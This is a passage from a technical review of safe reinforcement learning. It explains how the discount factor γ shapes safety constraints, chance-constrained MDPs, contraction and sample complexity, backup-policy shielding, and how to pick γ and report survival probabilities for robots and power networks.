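The first tests use three simulated humanoids, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, and set limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. Milosevic and colleagues compare the new method with EWA, which adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The score is the percentage of the gait cycle that falls within one standard deviation of measured human movement. The two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on every humanoid. On the humanoid with 90 muscles, the new method reached its best score after 21 million steps and EWA after 90 million. The difference in speed is uncertain because these figures come from three training runs per humanoid and from the best moment in training.

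The second tests use eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with limits on accumulated cost. The method greatly reduced violations overall compared with unconstrained training, but on the CarButton task, one version either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on λ. Milosevic and colleagues stress that the method discourages violations but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. The real system also keeps running after the modelled endings, as it does under an ordinary discount.

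### Limits on the chance of a high discounted cost

An expected cost can hide rare runs with very high costs. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead require that the discounted cost of a run stay at or below a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system whose next state depends on the present state and action.)

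This constraint does not guarantee safety over an infinite run, even though the sum includes every step, because late costs have almost no weight. If the only cost is 1 at first failure, the total for a run is γ^(exit time), which exceeds d only if the failure comes early enough. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the constraint limits the probability of failing within the first 458 steps but places no limit on later failures. For the policy with a hazard of 1 in 10,000, that probability is 4.5%, so the policy satisfies the constraint if δ is 5%.

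Lu and Yi's method tracks the remaining budget and stops at an explicit cut-off, a step after which all further costs together cannot exceed a small allowance. For costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and an allowance of 0.01, this step is 922. The method subtracts the allowance from the budget in advance, so the cut-off never makes a policy look safer than it is under the discounted constraint.

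The method's test case is a simulated power network with a storage battery, where the constraint allows a 15% chance that the discounted overload on transmission lines exceeds 0.3. By Markov's inequality, an expected discounted overload of at most 0.045 is enough to satisfy this constraint, but that stricter condition excludes some acceptable policies. The best policy under the chance constraint earned about 0.2% more than the best under the stricter condition. With 5,000 samples for every state and action, the method selected the better policy in all 60 trials. The theoretical guarantee covers deterministic policies and assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be hard.

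### What discounting makes possible

Discounting makes a program's value estimates converge to a single solution. Programs typically learn values by updating them repeatedly. The new value of a state depends on the present reward or margin and on γ times the old value of the next state. Each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction. Without discounting, the equation for survival may have several solutions, including zero everywhere. Hsu and colleagues and *λ-Reachability* both give contraction as the reason for introducing γ.

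The speed of convergence depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing an initial error to 1% of its size takes 459 updates. If the mean episode is an hour at 100 steps per second, guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 1.7 million updates.

Discounted values also change gradually when the model changes, unlike the probability of surviving forever. At γ = 0.99, adding a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per step to a system that never fails raises the discounted failure cost from zero to about one in 10 million. In general, an error of ε in a constant per-step chance of failure changes the cost by at most ε·γ/(1 − γ).

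This continuity matters for learning from samples. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no algorithm can learn nearly optimal policies for undiscounted safety requirements if the number of samples is fixed independently of the transition probabilities. For any such number, a fault can be too rare to appear in the samples and still determine whether the system survives. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements such as "never enter an unsafe state", is efficiently learnable in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide it. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that a discounted version of LTL avoids this obstacle, and that an algorithm can learn suitable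 policies without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

For some systems, the random ending is also realistic. An operator may recall a delivery robot at any moment for reasons unrelated to its condition. If the chance of a recall is the same at every step, γ describes the mission exactly. The description fails if the operator tends to recall robots that seem to be in trouble, or if stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight.

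### When the real system keeps running

Most machines run for longer than the discount factor implies. At 100 steps per second, γ = 0.99 implies an average operating time of one second, but a walking robot trained with that value will normally walk for longer. If the designer chose γ because training was stable at that value, the safety limit applies to an operating time the designer did not intend.

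A policy trained with a short horizon can stay safe for much longer than that horizon if γ is used only as a training device. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports that changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 in a pole-balancing task had no significant effect on the return or the number of failures. Perhaps a pole that is going to fall does so soon after the mistake, so even 50 steps are enough to connect the fall to the mistake. But when γ is only a training device, the evidence for safety comes from test runs of the policy, and the discounted limit adds little to it.

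A short horizon is more harmful when danger builds up slowly, because discounting rewards a policy for delaying failure as well as for preventing it. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a corresponding effect for success. If an episode ends as soon as the system succeeds or fails, the discounted objective may favour the policy that succeeds earlier, even when another is equally likely to succeed.

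Guarantees for a longer horizon also require more accuracy. Wagener and colleagues let a trusted backup policy take over whenever the learner proposes an action that raises the estimated discounted risk of failure by more than a threshold. In simulations of a point robot and a running robot, this led to far fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods. They guarantee that the learned policy is nearly as safe as the backup, within a margin that includes the threshold divided by 1 − γ. To keep that term to 1%, the threshold must be at most 10⁻⁴ for γ = 0.99, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for a mean episode of an hour.

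The designer can also leave safety undiscounted. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) discounts only the task reward and requires safety at every step. Its method allows an action only if a learned backup policy could then bring the system to a small region where a simple controller can hold it forever. The method kept a simulated vehicle and a ten-dimensional quadrotor model safe in all tests. The safety proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics, which rules out persistent Gaussian noise.

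### Choosing γ from the operating time

If the designer knows that the system will run for N steps and accepts a risk p over that time, the earlier bound shows how to set the limit. Requiring a discounted failure cost of at most

δ = p·γ^N

guarantees a risk of at most p within N steps. A smaller γ makes this limit extremely tight, while a larger one counts more failures that would happen after the mission. For small constant hazards, γ = N/(N + 1) excludes the fewest acceptable policies, and δ is then about p/e, or 0.37·p.

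For a one-hour mission at 100 steps per second with a 1% risk limit, this gives γ = 0.9999972 and δ = 0.37%. The largest constant hazard that passes is about 2.7 times smaller than the mission allows. Setting δ to 1% would remove this excess strictness if the hazard were constant, but a policy whose failures all came at the end of the hour could then pass with a 2.7% risk.

The discount on rewards does not have to change with the one on safety. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* defines its safety value with a discount factor of its own, so a designer can train for reward over seconds and measure safety over an hour. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps H, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that γ = 1 already gives finite sums. If training still needs a discount, the paper recommends

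γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

to keep the resulting bias in the probability of success at or below ξ. For an hour-long episode and a bias of 1%, the mean random episode has to be about 100 times as long as the real one.

A report of a discounted safety figure should state γ, the length of a step, and whether the cost covers only the first failure or every unsafe step. Step length matters because γ = 0.99 gives a mean episode of 100 steps, which lasts one second at 100 steps per second and ten seconds at 10 steps per second. Repeating the calculation with larger γ reveals risks that are hard to see over a short horizon. The two policies both have a cost of 0.98% at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9999 the cost is 50% for the policy with a constant hazard and 0.99% for the one that can fail only at the first step.

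The most useful figure to report alongside a discounted one is the undiscounted probability of surviving the intended operating time. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over an hour is below 1%, a team needs 299 independent hour-long runs without a failure. If missions are too long for such tests, the team can report an estimated decay rate, for instance from the eigenvalue method of Jang and colleagues. Readers can then use that rate to estimate the risk for any later operating time, as long as the conditions stay the same.
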